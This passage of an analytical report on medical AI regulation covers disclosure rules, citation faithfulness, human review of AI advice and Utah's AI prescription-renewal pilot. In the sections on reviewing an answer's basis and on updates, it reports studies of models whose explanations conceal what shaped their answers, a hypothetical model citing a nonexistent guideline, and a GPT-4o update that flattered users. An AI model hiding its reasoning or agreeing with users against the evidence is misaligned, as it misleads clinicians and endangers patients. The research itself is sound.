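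If a clinic's chatbot tells a patient that clarithromycin is safe with warfarin, the clinic must therefore show the patient both the notice and a way to contact someone. The contact details are more useful than the notice because a worried patient can act on them, although the law doesn't require anyone to answer outside office hours. If a nurse approves the same message after a quick glance, the clinic can drop the notice, and the patient can't tell how carefully the nurse read the message. These rules don't apply when someone uses ChatGPT at home, because OpenAI is not a clinic.

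AB 489, in force since January 2026, does cover companies that develop or deploy AI. It forbids terms, in advertising or in the product, that imply a licensed professional is giving the advice, and it lets the state's licensing boards enforce the ban. It does not require any notice. "AI Doctor", the app with the cartoon cardiologist, is an obvious target, but a company could still offer the same bad advice under a name that doesn't imply a licensed professional.

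Article 50 of the AI Act has the widest reach, covering general chatbots as well as medical devices, which few EU rules that affect medical answers do. Anyone who provides an AI system that talks directly to people must make clear that it is AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, and the postponement that the EU adopted in July was aimed at the high-risk duties. Nearly everyone who opens ChatGPT already knows that it is AI, so the notice is least useful on general chatbots, where most people ask their questions. The United Kingdom has no general duty of this kind.

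Notices affect how people regard advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 2,280 people the same medical advice with different stated sources. People rated the advice as less reliable, and were less willing to follow it, when the label mentioned AI, even if it also mentioned a doctor. They were judging scenarios, not deciding about their own health. The result still complicates the case for notices, because the label lowered trust regardless of whether the advice was good. A label could protect a patient from taking a dangerous tablet, but it could also delay a call for an ambulance.

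A useful warning would help people tell good answers from bad ones. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested three ways of discouraging blind trust in a language model's advice, including a disclaimer, on 400 people solving logic and estimation problems. People relied less on wrong advice, but they generally got no better at judging when to rely on the model's advice.

The wording of each answer may matter more than a permanent banner. For *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Such hedging can help only if a system hedges more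 when it is wrong, and the calibration results described earlier give little reason to assume it will.

Chatbots have almost stopped adding medical disclaimers. In *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found disclaimers in 26% of language models' answers in 2022 and about 1% in 2025. Their disappearance may matter little if readers had learned to skip them.

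### Whether a clinician can review the basis of an answer

In the United States, much software for doctors is exempt from medical device rules only if doctors can review the basis for its recommendations. In the EU, Article 13 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. Both rules depend on an answer having a basis that a doctor can inspect.

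Xu (2026), in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, argues that a language model's answer has no basis that a doctor can usefully read. The model produces the answer from a long series of token probabilities, and a rationale from the same model is just more output. A citation may be fabricated, or real but fail to support the sentence it follows. A single confident recommendation also hides how uncertain the model was.

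Xu illustrates this with an invented case. An 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat needs apixaban, a blood thinner. The drug's label halves the usual dose of 5 mg twice a day for anyone who meets two of three criteria: age 80 or over, weight of 60 kg or less, and blood creatinine (a sign of weak kidneys when high) of 1.5 mg/dL or more. The patient weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine of 1.7, so all three apply. The model reads these facts correctly but recommends the full dose and quotes a guideline that doesn't exist. The busy doctor approves it, and the patient bleeds severely.

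The case supports Xu's conclusion less than it seems to. The basis that mattered was the apixaban label, which the doctor could have reviewed but didn't. A doctor who opened it would have found the error within a minute or so, without knowing anything about token probabilities.

How much work such reviews take depends on how often the cited sources support the answers. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) made the largest medical measurement of this in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*. They put 800 common medical questions to seven models, split the answers into individual statements, and had a language model check whether the cited pages supported each one. Doctors reviewed a sample of these judgments and largely agreed with them. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses contained at least one unsupported statement. GPT-4o with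 web search did best, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one.

Unless most answers contained only one or two statements, the unsupported statements must be concentrated in some of the answers. If they were spread at random, an answer with five statements would have about a 17% chance (0.7^5) of containing none, but just over half of the answers contained none. A doctor who finds that one citation doesn't match its statement should therefore distrust the rest of that answer too.

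An unsupported statement may still be true, since a model can state a well-known fact and cite the wrong page. These models are also old, and products built for doctors search better sources than the open web. Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, still insist that developers validate the faithfulness of citations rather than assume it. That seems right for any product whose legal status depends on its citations.

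The evidence on models' own explanations is worse. For *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues reordered the options in sample questions so that the right answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions where it was wrong. Their explanations made A sound reasonable and almost never mentioned the pattern. Biases of this kind cut accuracy by as much as 36% in the tests.

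Later models that write out their reasoning before answering have a similar problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

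*Walk the Talk?* (2025), by Matton, Ness and colleagues, tested models' explanations of their answers to medical questions. They altered one fact in a question at a time, recorded whether the answer changed, and compared the facts that changed it with those the explanation cited. They found that some explanations misled the reader about which evidence had influenced the answer. All three studies used models that have since been replaced, so the percentages may no longer hold. But a doctor still cannot tell from an explanation alone whether it is faithful.

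Defenders of these tools can argue that how a tool produces a recommendation doesn't matter if the sources support it. A colleague who warns against clarithromycin may be remembering a lecture or a bad experience, but the warning is just as good if the drug label confirms it. Under the US statute, it matters whether the professional can review the "basis" for a recommendation, which can reasonably mean the evidence for it rather than the process that generated it.

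I find no fault with this for questions that a document can settle, such as a dose or an interaction.

Cited sources are less useful for checking a diagnosis, because no guideline states what is wrong with a particular patient. A doctor also can't tell from the cited sources what an answer left out. A tool may correctly cite a trial showing that clarithromycin cures pneumonia but never mention that the drug interacts with warfarin. And if a model's advice varied with a patient's race while its explanations never mentioned race, a doctor could not detect this by checking one well-sourced answer, only by comparing thousands.

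A short answer that shows the decisive passage from the label and the patient facts it used would be easier to check than a page of fluent reasoning. Longer explanations are not a remedy, since *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (Fraser, 2026) cites research linking a preference for long explanations to overestimates of a model's accuracy.

### Performance data for hospitals

A hospital can make some checks that a doctor has no time for, if it gets the information before it buys. In the United States, the most detailed disclosure requirements came from HTI-1, a rule issued by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme for health record software. From January 2025, a company whose certified software included a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about it, called source attributes. These covered who built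 and paid for the tool, the intended patients, known risks, training data, validation, performance and monitoring plans, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). For simpler tools that apply published evidence, the company had to provide 13, according to ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024).

According to Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability Focuses on AI*, language models would probably have counted as predictive tools if a record company supplied them to support decisions. ONC's *Decision Support Interventions* explains that it did not matter whether the record company or another firm had developed the tool. A tool that advised on antibiotics and was supplied with the hospital's record system would therefore probably have needed the 31 attributes, while a reference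 site that a doctor opened separately in a browser would not.

ONC has abolished this requirement through a later rule, HTI-5. It initially proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, and said the source attributes lacked demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removed only 14 criteria but still deleted the source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The change takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

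Nonalgorithmic reports ONC's reasons for the removal: clinicians rarely opened the attributes during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and for a federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers were hospitals' purchasing and safety teams, not doctors treating patients.

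The commenters had the better argument, because a doctor doesn't need to study the training data before each prescription if a committee studied it before the purchase. *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), an ONC leaflet, encouraged the wrong expectation by urging clinicians to ask their leaders and suppliers to "show me the source attributes!" Relying on the FDA for safety also doesn't work for decision support that is exempt from device law.

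Still, hospitals may lose less than the number 31 suggests. The companies described their own tools, and for a product built on someone else's foundation model, some of the answers would have contained almost no information. Patil and colleagues note that vendors of proprietary models often withhold the composition of the training data and sometimes even a precise version number.

Hospitals can ask for the same facts in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to ask again with every model update. A small clinic that buys a standard subscription has little power to insist and is also the buyer least able to do its own testing.

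Records from a different use of AI show what a buyer can learn by checking. Medicare, the US health programme mainly for older people, is testing AI that screens requests for treatment before the programme agrees to pay. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the approval rate to 84%, so reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. The AI may have been right to pass doubtful requests to a person, so this isn't an error rate. But the figure matters because the vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denials. The public knows it only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

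EU legislation is moving in the opposite direction. Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to come with instructions for use. These must give the system's accuracy and how the company measured it, foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm, and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. A hospital could use this information to reject a system that recommends antibiotics if nobody had tested it on patients over 80. For medical devices, the duty starts in August 2028, unless the pending reform removes it first.

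### How much approved devices disclose

Buyers can't always find the evidence for an officially approved device. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025, reviewed the public documents for 903 AI devices. The documents described a clinical performance study for 505 devices, or 56%, and stated that the company had not conducted one for another 24%. Of the 505 studies, 8% were prospective and 2% were randomised. Fewer than a third gave results by sex, and 23% addressed age groups.

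The reviewers searched only the FDA's website and acknowledge that companies may have given the agency evidence it did not publish. Their figures therefore measure public disclosure, not the quality of the testing. Still, unpublished studies are of little help to a hospital deciding what to buy.

Another review, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, covered 691 devices that the FDA cleared up to 2023. Only 47% of the public summaries gave the study's sample size, and 4.5% gave the participants' demographics. The median reported sample size was 300, which by the rule of three is too small to rule out an error rate just under 1%, even if the study found no errors.

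Trials are rarer still. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* linked 34 of the devices cleared by December 2025 to registered prospective trials. Three devices had been tested on outcomes such as death or hospital readmission.

Most of these products analyse scans, and few if any answer questions in ordinary language. Matching confirmed diagnoses is reasonable evidence that a scan reader works, so the lack of outcome trials matters less for these products than it would for a system that advises patients. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance from the FDA, suggests a more standard format and includes a sample "model card", a short summary of a model's purpose, data and performance. If every company used the same card, buyers could at least see what information each company had left out.

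### Confidential files for the regulator

Regulators can demand far more information than the public sees, but a device maker can disclose only what it knows. A start-up that builds an antibiotic adviser on another company's foundation model may not know what text the model was trained on or when that company will next change it.

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggested solving this with a foundation model device master file. The model's developer would send confidential information directly to the agency. According to Hall Render, this could include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, results on medical tests, safety measures and commitments about updates. The developer could then authorise the start-up to refer to the file in its application, and FDA reviewers would read the file without showing it to the start-up or the public.

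Drug regulation already lets a supplier disclose information to the regulator without revealing it to its customer. Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026) gives the example of a gel capsule company that may not want to reveal its ingredients to the drug maker that buys the capsules, although the FDA needs to know them to assess the drug.

Filing would not mean that the model was approved for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to prove that its finished product was safe and effective.

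The capsule comparison also exposes a weakness. A capsule only has to dissolve, and the drug maker can test that. A foundation model shapes every answer, and the start-up may not be allowed to read about the risks it has to manage. If the file recorded that the model tends to overlook drugs mentioned early in a long conversation, the FDA's reviewer would know this but the start-up might not. Under the AI Act, the developer has to tell the start-up directly.

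Filing would also be voluntary. A developer that wants medical customers has some reason to file, because one file could serve many applications, but a developer that earns little from medicine may prefer to keep its secrets. Files can go out of date, too. If a developer replaces its model in March but doesn't revise the file until June, a reviewer in April will be reading about the old model.

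## When a human must review the answer

Much of medical AI law relies on a person to catch the errors that testing and disclosure miss. How much protection this gives depends on what the person does. A doctor can approve each answer before anyone acts on it, for example by signing a prescription that software has drafted. A doctor can also let the software act and step in when something looks wrong. Often no professional is involved, as when a patient asks a chatbot whether clarithromycin is safe with warfarin.

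### What the law requires

| Arrangement | Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | US device policy | US state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professional approves each answer | Permits it, if the professional can understand and reject the output | May exempt the software, if the professional has the time and information to review its basis | Illinois requires it for therapy plans written by AI |
| A professional supervises and can intervene | Permits it, if the professional can override or stop the system | Normally treats the software as a device | Licensing law often prevents it; Utah waives parts of that law for pilots |
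| No professional is involved | Still requires that someone can oversee a high-risk system | Treats software with a medical purpose as a device, and has authorised some | Reserve acts such as prescribing for licensed people, but rarely reach a general chatbot's answers |

Article 14 of the AI Act, like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, does not yet apply to medical devices. Khan and Saeed describe it as requiring that clinicians be able to understand, question, override or suspend a decision that AI supports. It does not require a doctor to approve every answer, but the maker must design the system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias.

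The FDA has no general rule that a human must review what medical software produces. In 2018, for example, it authorised a system that screens diabetic patients' eyes without a specialist reading the images. UpDoc's insulin app, by contrast, is supervised, since it follows a clinician's plan. Review matters in US law mainly because it can exempt a tool for doctors from device regulation.

The FDA refuses to exempt software for urgent decisions because of automation bias. Cooley points out that the agency's guidance cites only a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute as evidence of this bias. That is thin support for a rule that affects so many products, but experiments on clinicians have since supported the agency's position.

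State laws are more specific. Since August 2025, Illinois has barred therapists from using AI-written treatment plans unless a licensed professional has reviewed and approved them. Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates. California requires a licensed professional to make the decision when an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. Apart from an Illinois ban on offering AI therapy to the public, these laws apply to professionals, clinics and insurers, so they don't require anyone to review the chatbot's answer to the warfarin question.

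### A simple model of review

Suppose that a system gives a wrong answer with probability e, and that the reviewer misses a share m of the wrong answers. The share of all answers that are wrong and still reach the patient is

e × m.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital's doctors check 10,000 answers from a system that is wrong 5% of the time. They miss 20% of the 500 errors, so 100 reach patients. The hospital then buys a system that is wrong only 2% of the time, which makes 200 errors in the same number of answers. If the doctors checked as carefully as before, they would miss 40. But after weeks of good answers they begin to skim and miss 60%, so 120 errors reach patients, more than with the old system. More errors get through whenever the miss rate rises by a larger factor than the error rate falls.

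Some evidence from outside medicine suggests that people do relax in this way. Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, had 181 recruiters assess job applications with AI help of varying quality. Those with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one, because they put in less effort. Errors are also harder to spot when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. If a system is wrong once in 10,000 answers, a doctor who checks 50 answers a day would see an error about once every 200 working days.

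Reviewers also overrule correct answers. If they do this to a share o of them, the total share of wrong decisions is

e × m + (1 − e) × o.

Suppose the doctors wrongly overrule 2% of the old system's correct answers and 1% of the new one's. With the old system, they miss 100 errors and overrule 190 correct answers, so review reduces wrong decisions from 500 to 290. With the new system, they miss 120 errors and overrule 98 correct answers, so review increases wrong decisions from 200 to 218.

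This count unrealistically treats every mistake as equally harmful. A missed error may give a patient a double dose of a blood thinner, while a spoiled answer may only delay a tablet by a day. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a spoiled answer, reviewing the new system is worthwhile again, because it reduces the total harm from 2,000 units to 1,298. The case for review therefore depends at least as much on the severity of errors as on their number.

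### Experiments with correct and faulty advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors catch errors in AI advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases, with suggestions from ChatGPT-4o that the doctors were free to ignore. Half the doctors, chosen at random, got correct suggestions throughout. The others got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The average diagnostic score was 85% in the group with correct advice and 73% in the group with faulty advice.

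All of these doctors had completed at least 20 hours of training in using AI, so making overseers aware of automation bias, as Article 14 intends, is unlikely to be enough. But the trial was small, and because it had no group working without AI, it can't show whether the faulty advice was worse than no advice.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. A standard image-reading model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. Showing the clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased model did not significantly reduce that drop.

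Experience helps reviewers somewhat in catching AI errors. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists breast scans with a rating that supposedly came from AI. When the rating was wrong, inexperienced readers got the scan right 20% of the time and very experienced readers 46%. When the rating was correct, both groups were right about 80% of the time. A rule that lets any licensed doctor review the answer doesn't account for this difference.

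These were all simulated cases. In real visits at the Kenyan clinics described earlier, clinicians fully or partly followed more than half of the harmful advice (m > 0.5), so their review removed less than half of the danger.

### When the system does better alone

In several trials, doctors using an AI did worse than the AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US doctors difficult written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. This suggests that the doctors who had GPT-4 often overruled it or failed to ask it the right questions.

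In later studies, doctors scored higher with AI than without it. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), the same group had 92 doctors make treatment decisions. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without, and about as high as GPT-4 alone. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a version of GPT-4 that compared its own opinion with the doctor's and discussed the differences. The 70 clinicians scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when the AI gave its opinion second and 85% when it went first. The AI alone scored 90%.

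The pattern also appears outside medicine. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. As models improve, adding a person will probably worsen results on more medical tasks.

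But "alone" is misleading here, as in the emergency study, because clinicians had already gathered the facts. These trials also used GPT-4 and closely related models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models have overtaken them and would probably score higher by themselves. But the model described above gives reason to expect that doctors would miss a larger share of the newer models' errors, which would be rarer.

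A regulator can vary the amount of human review according to risk. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which covered about 106,000 women, software scored each breast scan for risk. One radiologist read most scans, and two read those with the highest scores. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading, and the follow-up results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, showed no increase in cancers that surfaced between screenings. This is the best evidence for focusing human review on the riskiest cases. However, the trial tested a narrow task with a numerical score, and a chatbot that confidently gives a wrong answer about warfarin might not flag that answer for review.

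### Loss of skill

Reviewers can catch an error only if they know enough to recognise it, and that knowledge may fade once they start using AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy (*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). In examinations carried out without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after.

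The 19 doctors were experienced, so a lack of training doesn't explain the result. But the study was observational. Patients before and after may have differed, and the doctors' workload changed. The study also measured how well doctors spot things on a screen, and their ability to reason about drug interactions may fade more slowly or not at all. If the effect is real and general, m rises over the years even when reviewers try just as hard, and doctors become less able to take over when a hospital's system fails.

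### Utah's prescription renewals

Since January 2026, Utah has been testing a plan to phase out human review. Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors, uses AI to renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. The state waived some of its professional licensing rules to allow this.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how software may renew prescriptions. A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a patient on a new drug, change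 a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients can ask for a human at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to a doctor.

The original list of 192 drugs leaves out warfarin but includes apixaban, which needs no INR tests. A 79-year-old who weighs 58 kg meets one of the three criteria for a lower apixaban dose, so the full dose is right. At 80, the patient meets a second criterion and the full dose becomes too high. The software has the patient's age, but neither the pill bottle nor the dispensing record gives the weight or kidney test result needed to check the dose.

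The state office recognized this kind of risk, conceding in its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats. It still declined to require access to health records, partly because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider. Instead, it proposed that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video visit. For apixaban, it proposed questions about bleeding before every refill, a doctor's visit after about 90 days and current laboratory results on file. The condition about laboratory results is hard to reconcile with the memorandum's assurance that the list excludes drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring.

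The original plan was to relax doctors' review in three stages. Doctors would approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy, check every renewal afterwards for the next 1,000 patients, and then check a monthly sample of 5–10%. The office has since tightened the first stage. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own before it can advance, and the office must approve the move. The office also removed two drugs, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

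Even 250 renewals without a serious error would show only that the error rate is below about 1.2%. The final stage is even worse at finding rare mistakes. If the software issued 10,000 renewals in a month and ten were dangerous, a 5% sample would have only a 40% chance of including at least one of them. The reviewer would then have to notice it, and by then the patient might have finished the packet.

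Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, when a doctor still had to approve every renewal. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved. Reviewers considered 31% of the software's clinical refusals too cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals, which would help patients whose refusals were too cautious but could also let through more bad renewals.

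The 97% agreement rate is generous. A second doctor reviewed a case only when the first had objected, so the extra review could raise the rate but never lower it. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on what the AI had gathered, so they could easily overlook a question it had failed to ask. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, adds that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is encouraging, although doctors can also agree because neither read the case closely. The state has begun an independent evaluation.

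After about three months, the office's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents. It also noted that outside testers had found weaknesses when they deliberately manipulated the system, and that there was no robust evidence of benefit yet.

### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the programme immediately, pending further discussion. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and new interactions, and check whether the drug still works.

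The state refused the next day. It replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that doctors had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. It also complained that 11 of the 14 board members had signed the letter outside a public meeting. The reply about safety was fair for April, but it applied to the stage with full review, which the pilot is meant to move beyond. The board and the office have since formed a joint working group.

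Federal law is a separate problem, because Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, said in *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight* (Payne, 2026) that the pilot very likely broke federal device law. Her argument is strong, because the pilot's later stages remove the professional on whom the exemption for decision support depends. Zach Boyd, who directs the state office, agrees that the waiver does not affect federal law. But the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026).

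Utah has also allowed a second company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce requires its software to hand over to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. In the autumn the state let Nolla Health's software issue first prescriptions, but only for acne creams and gels. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a doctor approves prescriptions in advance for only the first 100 patients and, for the next 500, reviews them daily after the software has issued them. That is less advance review than refills get, even though the state office considers starting a treatment riskier. The best defence of this difference is that acne creams carry little risk.

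### The federal bill on AI prescribing

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025 as H.R. 238, would let AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. The system would need both FDA authorisation and permission under state law. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* suggests that the bill could displace state experiments like Utah's. That seems doubtful, since AI prescribing would remain illegal in any state that did not permit it. The larger change for Utah would be that Doctronic would need FDA authorisation.

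The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee on introduction. In July 2026, the Associated Press reported that federal law still did not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. A similar bill from Schweikert died in the previous Congress, and this one will lapse too unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

### The dispute over required review

Doctors' organisations mostly see review as protection. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged Utah's board to press for safeguards that preserve physician oversight. The experiments give this view some support, because doctors who received faulty advice still rejected a good part of it. The Utah office replies that ordinary review is often minimal. Covering doctors approve refills from a queue and check few of them individually, and pharmacists in most states can supply an emergency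 refill from the dispensing history alone. This is a good argument against holding AI to a standard that human review often doesn't meet. Figures on how closely doctors look at each refill would strengthen it, but the office admits that precise national data are limited.

A more cynical view is that the reviewer is there to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs responsibility for a system they barely control. In Xu's hypothetical example, a triage chatbot rates patients' suicide risk and clinicians accept 99% of its "low-risk" ratings. Xu would presume that such a system may lack real review, regardless of its paperwork. In Utah, every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, but according to the office, the doctor may approve it directly or through a protocol set for the AI. In the final stage, more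 than nine in ten renewals may be issued without the named doctor ever looking at them.

Putting a doctor's name on the prescription can still protect patients, because a doctor who could lose their licence has a reason to reject a careless protocol. This works only if the doctor sees the error data and has the power to stop the system. Stanford's Michelle Mello told Marketplace, for *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), that courts have not yet worked out who is liable when the system fails.

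The remaining objection is that compulsory review holds back systems that do better alone. Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argued in *The New York Times* in 2025 that doctors and AI should often divide the work instead of both doing the same task. Mello, who is a member of Utah's advisory group on healthcare AI, observes in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that many patients face physical or cost barriers to seeing a doctor for a renewal, and she thinks the pilot should be analyzed rather than dismissed. For a narrow task such as renewing a blood pressure tablet, the argument against compulsory review is persuasive if the results hold up. It is much weaker for open questions from patients, who often leave out facts that clinicians supplied in the trials.

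Much of this dispute depends on m, which a regulator could measure. A high approval rate doesn't show that m is high, because a careful doctor reviewing an excellent system would also approve 99% of its answers. To measure m, a company could plant known errors among the drafts. If it added 100 wrong renewals to 5,000 real ones and its doctors approved 40 of them, the miss rate would be about 40%, at least for errors of that kind. Airport security already tests baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays. The company would have to withdraw every planted renewal before it reached a pharmacy, and the planted errors would have to be as subtle as the software's real ones.

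## Monitoring, updates and liability after release

An AI system's answer to a medical question may satisfy a careful doctor today and be wrong six months from now, because the company has changed the product or because medicine has changed and the product hasn't been updated. Someone therefore has to keep checking the answers after release, and when the checks fail, courts have to decide who pays for the harm.

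### What can change

Companies regularly replace the model. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is also concerned about changes to the model's instructions, how a product retrieves documents and the filters that block unsafe answers. Even a short new instruction can change the advice, as it did in the triage tests.

An update can also make a product worse in ways that its tests don't measure. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company's routine tests had shown good results, and early users had seemed to like the update. Such a model could endanger a patient by agreeing that clarithromycin is safe to take with warfarin, a combination that can cause serious bleeding.

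The library behind a retrieval product changes whenever a publisher retracts an article or a drug company adds a warning to a label. Its users change too. As OpenEvidence grew, new users probably asked questions that its first few hundred users had not asked.

An AI system that answers medical questions can become wrong without any change to its code, because medical knowledge changes. In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which issues national advice on prevention, advised people aged 60 or over not to start taking daily aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke. Software that kept repeating the earlier advice, which had left the decision open for people in their sixties, was then outdated.

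Ramaswamy told Fox News that his team had tested ChatGPT Health at a single point in time and that frequent updates might change its performance. Updates might also change how any other system performs after a regulator has accepted its pre-release test results.

### Four ways to keep checking

The simplest control is to repeat the premarket benchmark periodically and after every change. Because the questions stay the same, the company can compare the old and new answers one by one. But a fixed set of questions becomes outdated, and it can't reveal problems in how the system answers questions that only real users ask.

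Independent clinicians can instead review a sample of real answers. Suppose that 1% of a product's answers contain a significant error and that clinicians check 500 random answers a month. They would expect to find about five errors. If the company investigates in any month when they find ten or more, it will get a false alarm roughly once every two and a half years. If an update doubles the error rate, the chance of triggering an investigation is 54% in the first month and 79% within two months.

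Reviewing a sample of answers works for common errors but not for rare ones. If the rate of dangerous errors doubles from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000, a sample of 500 has less than a 10% chance of including one. Reviewers can improve their chances of finding one by choosing more answers about blood thinners or chest pain, where errors do the most harm.

Automatic alerts can cover every answer, but software usually can't determine which answers are right, so the alerts have to rely on indirect signs, such as doctors rejecting more suggestions or fewer warfarin answers mentioning the INR. These signs can mislead. For example, a model that produces the answers people want to hear may get better ratings as its advice gets worse. According to Innolitics, the FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. An agent built on the same foundation model as the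 product might make the same mistakes.

The fourth control is the predetermined change control plan, in which a company states what it may change, how it will test each change and what result it must achieve. The FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington. UpDoc's plan is fairly easy to approve because the company can add a language without changing the code that calculates the insulin dose. When a language model writes the advice, no comparable part of the product stays fixed. The maker could promise that any new model will pass certain tests, but the FDA would be relying entirely on those tests to approve a model that nobody has built yet.

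### When a supplier replaces the model

Suppose a start-up sells hospitals an antibiotic adviser that the FDA has cleared as a device. The product runs on a foundation model that a large developer hosts. On 1 March the developer announces a better model and says it will switch off the old one on 1 June.

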